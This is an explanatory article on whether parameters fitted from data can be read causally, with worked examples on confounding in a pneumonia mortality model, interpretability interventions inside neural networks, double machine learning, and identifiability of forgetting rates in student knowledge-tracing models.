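# Causal interpretation of parameters estimated from data in learned AI systems

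## Fitted parameters and the two kinds of causal claim made from them

The parameters of a machine-learning system are numbers that a training procedure sets by fitting the system to data, and that stay fixed afterward. Examples are the coefficients of a regression, the weights of a neural network, and the forgetting rate in a model of how students learn. People often interpret parameters causally. A doctor who sees a negative coefficient for a diagnosis may conclude that the condition protects patients, and a researcher who studies a language model's weights may conclude that one component recalls facts while another copies names. Whether such conclusions are justified is a question for causal inference, the field that studies what would happen if somebody changed something. Much of the field's current vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

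### What fitting establishes

A straight line, ŷ = wx + c, predicts y from x with two parameters, w and c. Fitting the line means choosing the values of w and c that minimize a loss, which measures how far the predictions miss. The usual loss for a line is the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ − c)². The same principle applies to a large neural network, but the network has millions or billions of parameters, and training lowers its loss in many small steps.

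A network's parameters are the same for every input, while its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write each layer of a network as a function of the layer before it, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f_θ(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), starting from the input x, where θ denotes the parameters and a the activations.

The loss falls whenever x helps to predict y, whether or not x causes y. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) illustrates this with a drug and blood pressure. A well-fitted model predicts what pressure to expect in patients who take the drug, as long as new patients resemble the old ones. What pressure to expect if doctors give patients the drug is a separate question. Held-out observational data can check only the first answer.

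In one simulation, a drug lowers blood pressure, and regressions with different sets of inputs estimate the effect of its dose. A regression with one well-chosen extra variable recovered the true effect. Another, which also included a variable produced by hidden causes of both dose and pressure, fitted the data best but gave the dose a positive slope. Choosing by fit would have selected this second regression, which, when built into a larger model of the circulation, wrongly predicted that increasing the dose would raise pressure.

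Such wrong signs also occur in practice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a paper on clinical risk models, reports that the predictive coefficient for blood-pressure drugs commonly has the opposite sign to its causal value. Fixing the coefficient at the causal value makes the model predict less well.

Regression weights can be stable across training sets and still not make physical sense. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) sets two conditions for interpreting the weights physically. They should be similar when fitted on independently drawn training sets, and their signs and sizes should make physical sense, so that similar features do not get large weights of opposite sign.

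### Claims about the world and claims about the model

A causal claim made from fitted parameters can be about the world or about the model. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" is about patients, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained a model on their records. "This head supplies the name" is about how an attention head, a component of a language model that carries information from one position in a text to another, affects the model's output. A claim about a model can be true when the corresponding claim about the world is false. For example, entering "asthma" into a pneumonia model may well lower the risk it predicts, even if asthma does patients no good and merely goes along with more intensive treatment.

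To support a causal claim about the world, researchers need an intervention in the world, such as a randomised trial, or observational data together with assumptions strong enough to replace the trial. For a claim about the model, they need to intervene inside the model, for example by ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its value with an uninformative one, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. Both methods cost little compared with a clinical trial, but their results depend on design choices such as which replacement value to use.

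Published work sometimes confuses the two kinds of claim. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) examines methods that divide a model's prediction among its input features, and lists misreadings found in applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution score. Another is that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". The standard methods support neither claim without strong further assumptions. Changing the input and rerunning the model would test the first claim, which is about the model, but not the second, which is about the phenomenon.

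### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of others. *The Causal-Neural Connection*, by Xia, Lee and colleagues, uses a formal definition with four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest V; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

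Suppose that half of all patients have an underlying tendency to high blood pressure (H = 1) and half do not (H = 0). Doctors prescribe a drug (X = 1) to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Blood pressure is then Y = 120 + 30H − 10X. Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, and each has its own answer in this example.

- Association (seeing): what is the average pressure among patients who take the drug? Nine in ten of them have H = 1, so the average is 120 + 27 − 10 = 137. Among the others it is 123. A regression of Y on X alone therefore gives X a coefficient of +14.
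- Intervention (doing): what would the average be if everyone took the drug? Under do(X = 1) the prescribing rule no longer applies, half of the patients have H = 1, and the average is 125. Under do(X = 0) it is 135. The effect of the drug is −10.
- Counterfactual (imagining): a certain patient takes the drug and has a pressure of 140. What would it have been without the drug? Only H = 1 yields 140 in a treated patient. Keeping H = 1 and setting X = 0 gives 150.

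The coefficient of +14 is correct for predicting pressure from prescriptions, but it is not the drug's effect, because H is a confounder that influences both the prescription and the pressure. If the records included H, a regression of pressure on both the prescription and H would give the prescription a coefficient of −10. Without H, the records are not enough to determine the drug's effect. Consider a rival model that omits H and in which the drug itself raises average pressure. In this model, pressure is 140 in nine out of ten treated patients and 110 in the tenth, while it is 120 in nine out of ten untreated patients and 150 in the tenth. The model generates exactly the same records of X and Y, but in it the drug does raise average pressure by 14.

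Xia and colleagues prove that neural networks arranged as a structural causal model can represent any structural causal model of the kind they study, including all its interventions and counterfactuals. They also prove that for almost every such model (the exceptions have measure zero), a network can match all the observational data and still give wrong answers about interventions. More capacity does not fix this. An assumption about which variables can affect which helps, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as that assumption.

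### A trained network as a causal model

With a network's internals the situation is much better. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network as three equations,

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations and Y is the output. This is already a structural causal model. The input plays the part of the background variables, and setting a neuron to zero is an intervention in the exact sense of do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a language model of 7 billion parameters in the same way, taking the graph of its computation as its causal graph. They add that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data. A network is a causal model of its own computation, and whether it also mirrors the process behind the data is a separate question.

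Experimenters in the world intervene because they do not know the equations. A neural network's equations are already known, and *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons merely reproduces the known architecture. What remains to be discovered is mostly a shorter description, such as a procedure with a handful of steps, because billions of equations explain very little to a human reader. Such a procedure is also a structural causal model, and the notation in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) covers both symbolic computations and neural networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) compares a logical rule, which returns "true" when its inputs are all true, with a small linear network that gets every case right. Their outputs agree, but finding out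 whether the rule's intermediate steps correspond to anything inside the network requires intervening on both and comparing the results.

Even then, the answer can depend on which interventions an explanation must predict correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a small network whose input X is 0 or 1. Its two hidden nodes, A and B, both take the value of X, and the network outputs 0 only when both nodes are 0. If B is ablated by setting it to 0, the output still equals X, so the explanation that A alone produces the output matches the network's behaviour. The explanation that B alone produces it matches equally well. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help choose between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. But if A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation that omits A predicts 0. An explanation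 that must predict interventions like this correctly for both nodes has to include both. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but the paper acknowledges that finding them in a large network is the open problem.

The three levels of question also apply inside a network. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chatbot refusing harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusal, then refusal can be read from that layer, but this does not yet show what the layer does. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, though this may be one mechanism among several. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in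 practice. This seems too strong for claims about raw activations, because researchers can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with one value changed. Their doubt has more force for claims about concepts, such as what would have happened had the model recognised the request as harmful, because researchers must first establish which activations amount to recognising it.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. That figure depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" to a level of claim, and some authors may use the verb out of habit, without intending a causal meaning.

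### Estimands and what evidence can identify

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question asked. In the drug example, it is the difference between average pressure under do(X = 1) and under do(X = 0), which is −10. The regression on X alone accurately estimates a different quantity. For experiments inside a network, Asiaee defines the estimand as the average of a score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, an explanation that holds when the experimenter swaps a tenth of the internal variables may fail when they swap half.

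An estimand is identifiable if the kind of evidence available, under stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Hypotheses or parameter values that cannot be distinguished using that evidence form an equivalence class.

A minimal example is the model y = abx, with parameters a and b. Its squared-error loss is Σ(yᵢ − abxᵢ)², which depends on a and b only through their product. If the data follow y = 6x, the loss is zero for a = 2 and b = 3, for a = 1 and b = 6, and for a = −1 and b = −6. The equivalence class is the whole curve ab = 6. Input variation rich enough to reveal a parameter is called excitation. Here the data determine the product ab as long as x is not always zero, but no amount of excitation can determine a or b individually.

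Larger models have the same freedom in less obvious forms. Joshi and colleagues use the example of an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it. Inserting any invertible transformation after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the loss exactly the same but changes what every internal coordinate means.

These problems differ from sampling error, which shrinks as data are added. By the bound that Asiaee uses for a score between 0 and 1, estimating an average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many, 2,952. For y = abx, a million more pairs of x and y would make the estimate of 6 for the product ab more precise but would not narrow the possible values of a. Van Aalst and colleagues call a parameter structurally non-identifiable when even noise-free data cannot determine it, and practically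 non-identifiable when the available data do not. They cite a 2007 survey by Gutenkunst and colleagues of seventeen published models in systems biology. In every model, some parameters affected the model's behaviour many orders of magnitude more strongly than others. Such models can predict well within the range they were fitted to even when many of their parameter values are poorly determined.

Suppose that x acts on y through an intermediate quantity h, with h = ax and y = bh. More observations of x and y can determine only the product ab, but setting h to 1 makes y equal to b, and dividing the product by b then gives a. In the world, someone must be able to set h. In a trained network, h is an activation that anyone with the weights can set, and the experiment is hardly necessary because a and b can be read from the weights. The value of b found this way applies only to that network. A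 second training run on the same data, from a different starting point, may produce different values of a and b but make identical predictions.

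## A pneumonia model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. They had the records of 14,199 adult patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of these patients and tested the models on the other 4,352 (*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, 1997). The inputs were 46 findings from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The death rate among patients predicted to survive differed by less than one percentage point between models.

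One of the eight methods, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), produced if-then rules. On one of the project's datasets, it produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the episode. The project's logistic regression also had a negative weight for asthma. The neural networks were the most accurate models and were candidates for a clinical trial. The researchers could delete a bad rule or change a regression weight, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind a neural network contained, so they decided against using one on patients.

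### The additive model and its asthma term

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same records with a generalized additive model, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. Each fⱼ is a curve fitted to one input, and the second sum covers ten pairs of inputs, which makes 56 terms in all. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Because the asthma term is a separate part of the sum, anyone can see from a graph that its contribution was negative.

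The model's accuracy did not reveal this problem. One common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees.

According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. In a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Both explanations are plausible, but the 2015 paper gives no data for either, and none of the 46 inputs records what treatment a patient received. The database also contained only admitted patients. If doctors admitted asthma patients with mild pneumonia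 but sent home other patients who were no sicker, the asthma patients in the records would have been less ill on average, whatever care they received.

Like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care is the reason here too. A missing blood test also lowered it, which suggests that doctors seldom ordered the test for patients who looked healthy.

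### How a true pattern can mislead a decision

In an invented example, asthma doubles the risk of death, but intensive care cuts any patient's risk by three quarters, and asthma patients receive it far more often. Asthma can then be associated with fewer recorded deaths.

| | Risk without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share who receive it | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
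| No asthma | 10% | 2.5% | 20% | 8.5% |

The recorded risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% with asthma and 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.5% without. A logistic regression with asthma as its only input would give it a weight of −0.29.

Asthma leads doctors to choose intensive care, which prevents deaths, so treatment lies on the path from asthma to survival. If nothing else influences both asthma and death, the difference of −2 points is the total effect of asthma under current care, which is the risk under do(asthma = 1) minus the risk under do(asthma = 0) while doctors keep treating patients as they do now. If asthma patients received intensive care only as often as other patients do, their risk would be 17%. Asthma therefore adds 8.5 points at the other patients' level of care, and the extra care lowers the risk by 10.5 points.

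A hospital deciding whom to send home needs a different estimand, the amount by which intensive care reduces a given patient's risk. Intensive care reduces the risk by 15 percentage points for asthma patients and by 7.5 for others, so the patients with the lower predicted risk benefit twice as much from it. If the hospital relied on the prediction and withheld intensive care from all asthma patients, deaths among them would rise from 65 to 200 per thousand.

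Cooper and colleagues had stated that such a decision assumes that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They considered it unethical to test this by sending patients home at random. Instead they proposed a trial that would give randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians had no access.

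Caruana and colleagues repair their model by setting the asthma term to zero, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Zero would still be too low in the invented example, and the records don't contain the right positive value, so it has to come from medical knowledge. Removing asthma from the inputs and refitting might not be enough either, since correlated inputs such as wheezing could take over part of its contribution. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In another talk, Caruana (2022) called it a good model for health insurers, who presumably care about deaths under the treatment that patients actually get.

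### Structural and reduced-form parameters

Let p be the share of asthma patients who receive intensive care and q the share of other patients who do. In percentage points, the difference in recorded risk is

(20 − 15p) − (10 − 7.5q) = 10 − 15p + 7.5q.

Economists call a parameter structural if it describes one mechanism and keeps its value when other mechanisms change. In this example, the two risks without intensive care and the three-quarters reduction are structural. The fitted difference between asthma patients and others is a reduced-form parameter, which combines the effects of the disease, the treatment and the doctors' habits. With q at 20%, the difference is negative whenever p is above about 77%. A hospital with the same kinds of patients and equally good intensive care, but fewer beds, could find a positive difference. Records of asthma and death alone are not enough to determine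 the structural parameters.

A reduced-form parameter can predict well for as long as the habits behind it last, but using a prediction model may change those habits. In the asthma example the harm would at least show up as a prediction error, because 20% of the asthma patients would die when the model had predicted 6.5%, but in other cases it does not. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in April 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy takes radiotherapy away from the patients it would have helped.

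Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of patients with fast tumours survive with it and 20% without it. Before the new policy, everyone receives radiotherapy and the survival rates of the two groups differ by 30 percentage points. Under the policy, patients with fast tumours no longer receive it, and the difference grows to 50 points. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because more patients with fast tumours die within six months.

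Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove results of this kind for a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature and an old policy of treating either everyone or no one. They also examine calibration, meaning that, for example, 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Accuracy can also fall because a model is helping patients, as when high-risk patients receive effective treatment and survive. They therefore recommend judging a model by patients' outcomes, ideally in a trial that randomises which caregivers have access to it. Cooper and colleagues proposed something similar in 1997.

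Another option is to build the treatment into the prediction. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* applies several such models to the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. For blood-pressure drugs, one model gave inconsistent risk estimates over time. A second gave consistent estimates and still separated high-risk from low-risk patients.

### Confounding and omitted variables

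In the invented example, intensive care is an effect of asthma, not a confounder. But the severity of the illness would confound a comparison between patients who received intensive care and those who did not, because doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care and those patients are also the most likely to die.

In a linear regression, a formula gives the size of the error. Suppose that

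Y = βD + γU + ε,

where D is the treatment, U is a confounder, and the error ε is uncorrelated with both. If an analyst leaves U out, the coefficient of D becomes

β + γδ, with δ = Cov(D, U)/Var(D).

The number δ is the slope in a regression of U on D, and γδ is the omitted-variable bias. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the drug's effect was −10 and a tendency to high pressure added 30. The tendency was present in 90% of patients who took the drug and 10% of those who did not, so δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The formula gives −10 + 30 × 0.8 = +14, the same misleading coefficient as in that example.

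The same algebra applies when D influences U, but γδ is then the part of D's effect that passes through U, and β + γδ is D's total effect, without bias. Linear models with the arrow in either direction can fit the same data on D, U and Y equally well. The analyst has to know which variable influences the other to decide whether γδ is bias or part of D's total effect.

Asthma may itself have confounders. People who see a doctor regularly are more likely to have a diagnosis of asthma, and they may also get earlier treatment for pneumonia. The hospital database also used the same code for patients without asthma and patients whose records did not mention it.

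### The Table 2 fallacy

Adjusting for the right confounders can give one regression coefficient a causal meaning without giving the others one. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes the mistake of interpreting all the coefficients the same way. The name refers to the second table of many medical papers, which lists every adjusted coefficient from a single model.

In the blood-pressure example, a regression on both the drug and the underlying tendency gives coefficients of −10 for the drug and +30 for the tendency. The drug's coefficient is its total effect, but the tendency's coefficient is its effect only among patients with the same treatment. Patients with the tendency are 80 percentage points more likely to take the drug, which lowers their pressure by 8 on average, so the total effect of the tendency is 22. *Reflection on modern methods* explains that estimating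 the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and its inputs include findings that asthma can affect, such as wheezing and blood oxygen level. They also include a count of chronic conditions, which runs from 0 to 10. Cooper and colleagues list ten such conditions, including asthma. If the other nine stay the same, asthma raises a patient's count by one, so the model divides the contribution of asthma between the asthma term and the count. Even if doctors never changed how they treat anyone, the asthma term would therefore not be the total effect of asthma on the risk of death.

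### Double machine learning

A better approach is to choose in advance the one parameter that should have a causal meaning, and to use flexible models for everything else. Victor Chernozhukov and five co-authors developed such a method in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). In its simplest setting, two equations describe the data:

Y = θD + g(X) + ε
D = m(X) + v

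Y is the outcome, D is the treatment, and X is a possibly long list of confounders. The functions g and m can have any shape. The error v averages zero for any values of X, and the error ε averages zero for any values of X and D. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, call functions like g and m nuisance functions because the analyst needs them only to identify θ.

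Averaging the first equation over patients with the same X gives E[Y|X] = θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g:

Y − E[Y|X] = θ(D − m(X)) + ε.

What remains is a regression with one input and one coefficient. The method has four steps:

1. Split the records into several parts, for example five.
2. For each part, use the other four to train one model that predicts Y from X and another that predicts D from X.
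3. In the part left out, subtract the predictions from the actual values. This leaves the residuals Ỹ and D̃.
4. Regress Ỹ on D̃ across all five parts, so that θ̂ = ΣD̃Ỹ / ΣD̃².

In the blood-pressure example, D is the drug and X is the underlying tendency. Among patients with the tendency, 90% take the drug and the average pressure is 141. Those who take the drug have a pressure of 140, so D̃ = 0.1 and Ỹ = −1. Those who do not take it have a pressure of 150, so D̃ = −0.9 and Ỹ = 9. The ratio Ỹ/D̃ is −10 for both groups, and also for patients without the tendency.

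Ahrens and colleagues explain that estimating nuisance functions introduces two biases. The first arises because flexible models smooth over some of the real pattern and so leave some confounding in place. Subtracting predictions from both Y and D makes this bias small, because the prediction errors affect θ̂ only through their product and the square of the error in predicting D. If both errors are about 0.1 in suitable units, they contribute about 0.01. The second bias arises when a model has fitted the noise in the same records the analyst uses to estimate θ, and splitting the data prevents this.

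θ has a causal meaning only under further conditions. X must contain every confounder of D and Y and nothing that D influences. Patients with the same X must also differ in treatment, since otherwise D̃ is zero and there is nothing to compare. The first equation also assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) shows how to estimate average effects with the same approach, but the estimates still depend on having the right confounders. Accurate predictions of Y and D can't show that X contains every confounder. Even when all these conditions hold, the fitted g has no causal meaning.

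For pneumonia, D would be intensive care, and X would be asthma and the other findings at admission. The hospital records would have needed to include who received intensive care, as well as anything else doctors noticed when they chose it. The timing of the findings is also a problem, because Cooper and colleagues used each patient's most abnormal values from the first 48 hours in hospital, and intensive care could have changed some of those values.

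## Forgetting rates fitted to the records of students

The pneumonia model's asthma term mixed several causes, and nobody built the model to describe what asthma does to patients. Other models start from an equation for the process that produced the data, and their parameters have names such as "forgetting rate" before fitting. Tutoring software uses such models for knowledge tracing, which is estimating what students know from their right and wrong answers.

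Calling a parameter a forgetting rate makes the causal claim that a student's knowledge would decline at that rate if practice stopped, that is, under do(practice = 0). The parameter may not measure forgetting, and researchers have argued for almost twenty years about what the parameters of such models mean.

### The dispute over Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced Bayesian Knowledge Tracing in the mid-1990s, and it is still in wide use. The model assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. It has four parameters for each skill, all of them probabilities:

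- initial knowledge, K₀: the student knows the skill at the start;
- learning, T: a student who does not know the skill learns it from one practice attempt;
- guess, g: a student who does not know the skill answers correctly anyway;
- slip, s: a student who knows the skill answers wrongly.

Later versions of Bayesian knowledge tracing add a probability of forgetting. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents software for fitting the model and describes its parameters as corresponding to "interpretable cognitive processes". Researchers interpret the parameters this way when they study teaching, for example to ask whether help makes students learn faster or only guess better.

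Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, questioned this use with three invented sets of parameters. The last two columns below follow from their numbers.

| | K₀ | T | Guess | Slip | First answer correct | Second correct, if the first was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 53% | 95% |
| Set 2 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 53% | 74% |
| Set 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 53% | 58% |

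The share of students who answer correctly at attempt n is

(1 − s) − (1 − s − g)(1 − K₀)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹.

All three sets give an average performance of about 0.95 − 0.42 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so its graph looks the same whichever set is true. But under set 1 more than half the students know the skill at the start, while under set 3 almost none do. A tutor relying on set 3 would also require eight more practice attempts before declaring the skill mastered. Beck and Chang concluded that the model is not identifiable and that even large amounts of performance data cannot determine its parameters.

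Ten years later, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, rejected this diagnosis. Using a known result about models with hidden states, they showed that the parameters are identifiable under mild conditions. The last column of the table shows a difference between the parameter sets that appears in individual students' answer sequences but not in the average curve. Under set 1 nobody guesses, so a student who answers correctly must know the skill and will probably answer correctly again. Under set 3 nearly all the first correct answers are lucky guesses, and the next answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, likewise separates two forms of the model, only one of which uses each student's own answers to update the estimate of what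 that student knows.

Doroudi and Brunskill argued that the real difficulty is semantic model degeneracy, in which the best-fitting parameters can contradict the ideas behind the model. For example, a slip probability above one half means that students who know a skill usually get it wrong. They obtained degenerate parameters by fitting Bayesian Knowledge Tracing to the answers of simulated students who learn differently from how the model assumes. Degeneracy differs from non-identifiability, in which many values of a parameter fit equally well. A single value of a degenerate parameter may fit best, but it does not measure what the parameter's name suggests. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (2019), the same researchers add that a tutor whose model makes wrong assumptions about learning can treat groups of students inequitably.

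Beck and Chang's remedy was to fit the model with prior distributions, which specify in advance which parameter values are plausible. They tested it on 360 children who used a reading tutor in 2002–2003, treating each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill. Without priors, the fitted model implied that children needed 5,306 encounters with the word "Rome" to master it. With priors, the figure was 16. A word's frequency in English text explained 16% of the variation in fitted initial knowledge with priors and 1% without. This check is modest but fair, because the frequencies did not come from the tutor's records and were not used to set the priors.

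When data are scarce, as they are for a rare word, the estimate mostly reflects the prior the researchers chose. Pradhan and colleagues also use priors and cap guess and slip at 0.5, but they still count identifiability among the model's well-known problems. In their worked example, they simulated 100 students answering 30 problems, with a true forgetting probability of 0.01 per attempt. Their software estimated 0.022, more than two standard deviations too high. This was only one simulated class, but the software was fitting the same model that had generated the data.

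### An equation for mastery

Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, a preprint from October, study a model in which knowledge changes continuously. The mastery of a concept, k, lies between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). For the first of two concepts, the equation is

dk₁/dt = [A₁₁φ₁(p₁) + A₁₂φ₂(p₂)](1 − k₁) − Λ₁k₁, where φⱼ(p) = 1 − e^(−αⱼp).

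The first part is acquisition and the second is decay. The inputs p₁ and p₂ are the intensities with which the student is practising each concept at the moment. Everything else apart from k₁ is a parameter:

- Λ₁ is the forgetting rate. Without practice, mastery decays exponentially at this rate.
- A₁₁ determines how strongly practice of concept 1 raises mastery of concept 1.
- A₁₂ does the same for practice of concept 2, so it describes how learning one concept helps with another.
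- α₁ and α₂ are gains. They determine how quickly extra practice stops adding anything, since φ levels off at 1.

The factor (1 − k₁) slows learning as mastery approaches 1. The second concept has an equation of the same form, so there are eight parameters in total.

Nobody can observe mastery directly, so another equation links it to answers. The probability of a correct answer is σ(β(k − ½) − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each topic has its own δ, which measures how hard its questions are, and its own β, which measures how much mastery matters for answering them.

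The model predicts answers rather poorly. On ASSISTments-2017, a standard collection of student records, its AUC was 0.607, compared with 0.627 for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and 0.697 for a neural network. Kostanian and Beklaryan justify the model on the grounds that they can prove under which conditions its parameters are identifiable. They then ask whether real records meet those conditions.

### Practice schedules that reveal the parameters

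Identifying this model's parameters requires variation in the practice schedule (excitation). For two concepts, Kostanian and Beklaryan require three kinds of interval: rest from both concepts, practice of concept 1 alone at varying intensity, and practice of concept 2 alone at varying intensity. They prove that, with these intervals, exact measurements of mastery determine all eight parameters, and they give a formula for each.

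1. Rest reveals the forgetting rates. With p₁ = p₂ = 0, only decay remains, so Λ = ln(k_start/k_end)/time. If mastery falls from 0.80 to 0.60 over 10 days, then Λ = ln(0.80/0.60)/10 ≈ 0.029 per day.
2. Practising concept 1 alone reveals α₁ and A₁₁. Once Λ₁ is known, the quantity g = (dk₁/dt + Λ₁k₁)/(1 − k₁) can be calculated from the measurements, and it equals A₁₁(1 − e^(−α₁p₁)). Dividing g at one intensity by g at another cancels A₁₁. If intensity doubles from 1 to 2, the ratio is (1 − e^(−2α₁))/(1 − e^(−α₁)), which simplifies to 1 + e^(−α₁). A ratio of 1.5 therefore gives α₁ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If g was 0.10 at the lower intensity, A₁₁ is 0.10/0.5 = 0.20.
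3. The same interval reveals A₂₁, the effect of practising concept 1 on mastery of concept 2, because any acquisition of concept 2 during it must come from practice of concept 1.
4. Practising concept 2 alone reveals α₂, A₂₂ and A₁₂ in the same way.

Step 2 works because the ratio falls steadily from 2 to 1 as the gain rises, so each ratio corresponds to exactly one gain. With a single intensity there is no ratio to calculate. A value of g = 0.10 at intensity 1 could come from A₁₁ = 0.20 and α₁ = 0.69, or from A₁₁ = 0.11 and α₁ = 2.3. The data determine only a product, as in the model y = abx.

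Without rest, the forgetting rate is in similar trouble. Under steady practice, mastery settles where acquisition and decay balance. If a stands for the whole bracket in the equation, this level is

k* = a/(a + Λ).

A student with a = 0.09 and Λ = 0.03 per day settles at a mastery of 0.75, and so does a student with a = 0.03 and Λ = 0.01. The first student learns and forgets three times as fast as the second, but once both have settled, their mastery is identical for as long as they keep practising. After ten days of rest, the first would be at 0.56 and the second at 0.68.

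The proof covers two concepts. Kostanian and Beklaryan conjecture that the result holds for any number. In a simulation with five concepts and a suitable practice schedule, training perfectly recovered which concepts helped with which others.

### Structural and practical identifiability

The theorem concerns structural identifiability, which assumes error-free data, not practical identifiability, which depends on the data actually available. A model that fails the structural test for a given input also fails the practical one, but passing the structural test guarantees little about real data.

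In the rest example, suppose that each measurement of mastery may be wrong by 0.01. After ten days of rest, the estimated forgetting rate would lie between 0.026 and 0.032 per day, close to the true 0.029. After one day, it could lie between 0.003 and 0.054. After one hour, mastery would have fallen by only 0.001, a tenth of the possible error.

Kostanian and Beklaryan measured how noise affects the estimates from their formulas for two concepts. Without noise, the error was zero up to the computer's rounding. With noise of 0.01 in the mastery values, the relative error was 18%. With 0.02 it was 75%, and with 0.05 the estimates were off by a factor of more than thirty. The estimates fail at step 2, because no gain matches the ratio for doubled practice if noise pushes that ratio above 2 or below 1. They therefore advise varying the intensity of practice by at least a factor of two and leaving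 real periods of rest.

Fitting software may not warn users about such problems. Analysts can detect them by data cloning, which means fitting the model to many copies of the same data. If the data determine a parameter, the variance of its estimate should be inversely proportional to the number of copies. The online statistics exchange *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) applies this method to the decay equation x′ = −kx and to a version with two parameters, x′ = −λ₁λ₂x. In the second equation, as in y = abx, the data can determine only the product of the two parameters, but the software gave no warnings.

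### A strong correlation in the records of 25,000 students

Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted the model to records of 25,000 students and 39 topics from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese online learning platform. They trained the model five times from different random starting points. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics, where 1 would mean that both put the topics in exactly the same order. The correlation was still 0.78 after allowing for the number of answers per topic, and the five runs agreed almost perfectly. It seems natural that students forget hard material faster, and Kostanian and Beklaryan say that by the usual standards of their field this result would count as successful recovery of an interpretable quantity.

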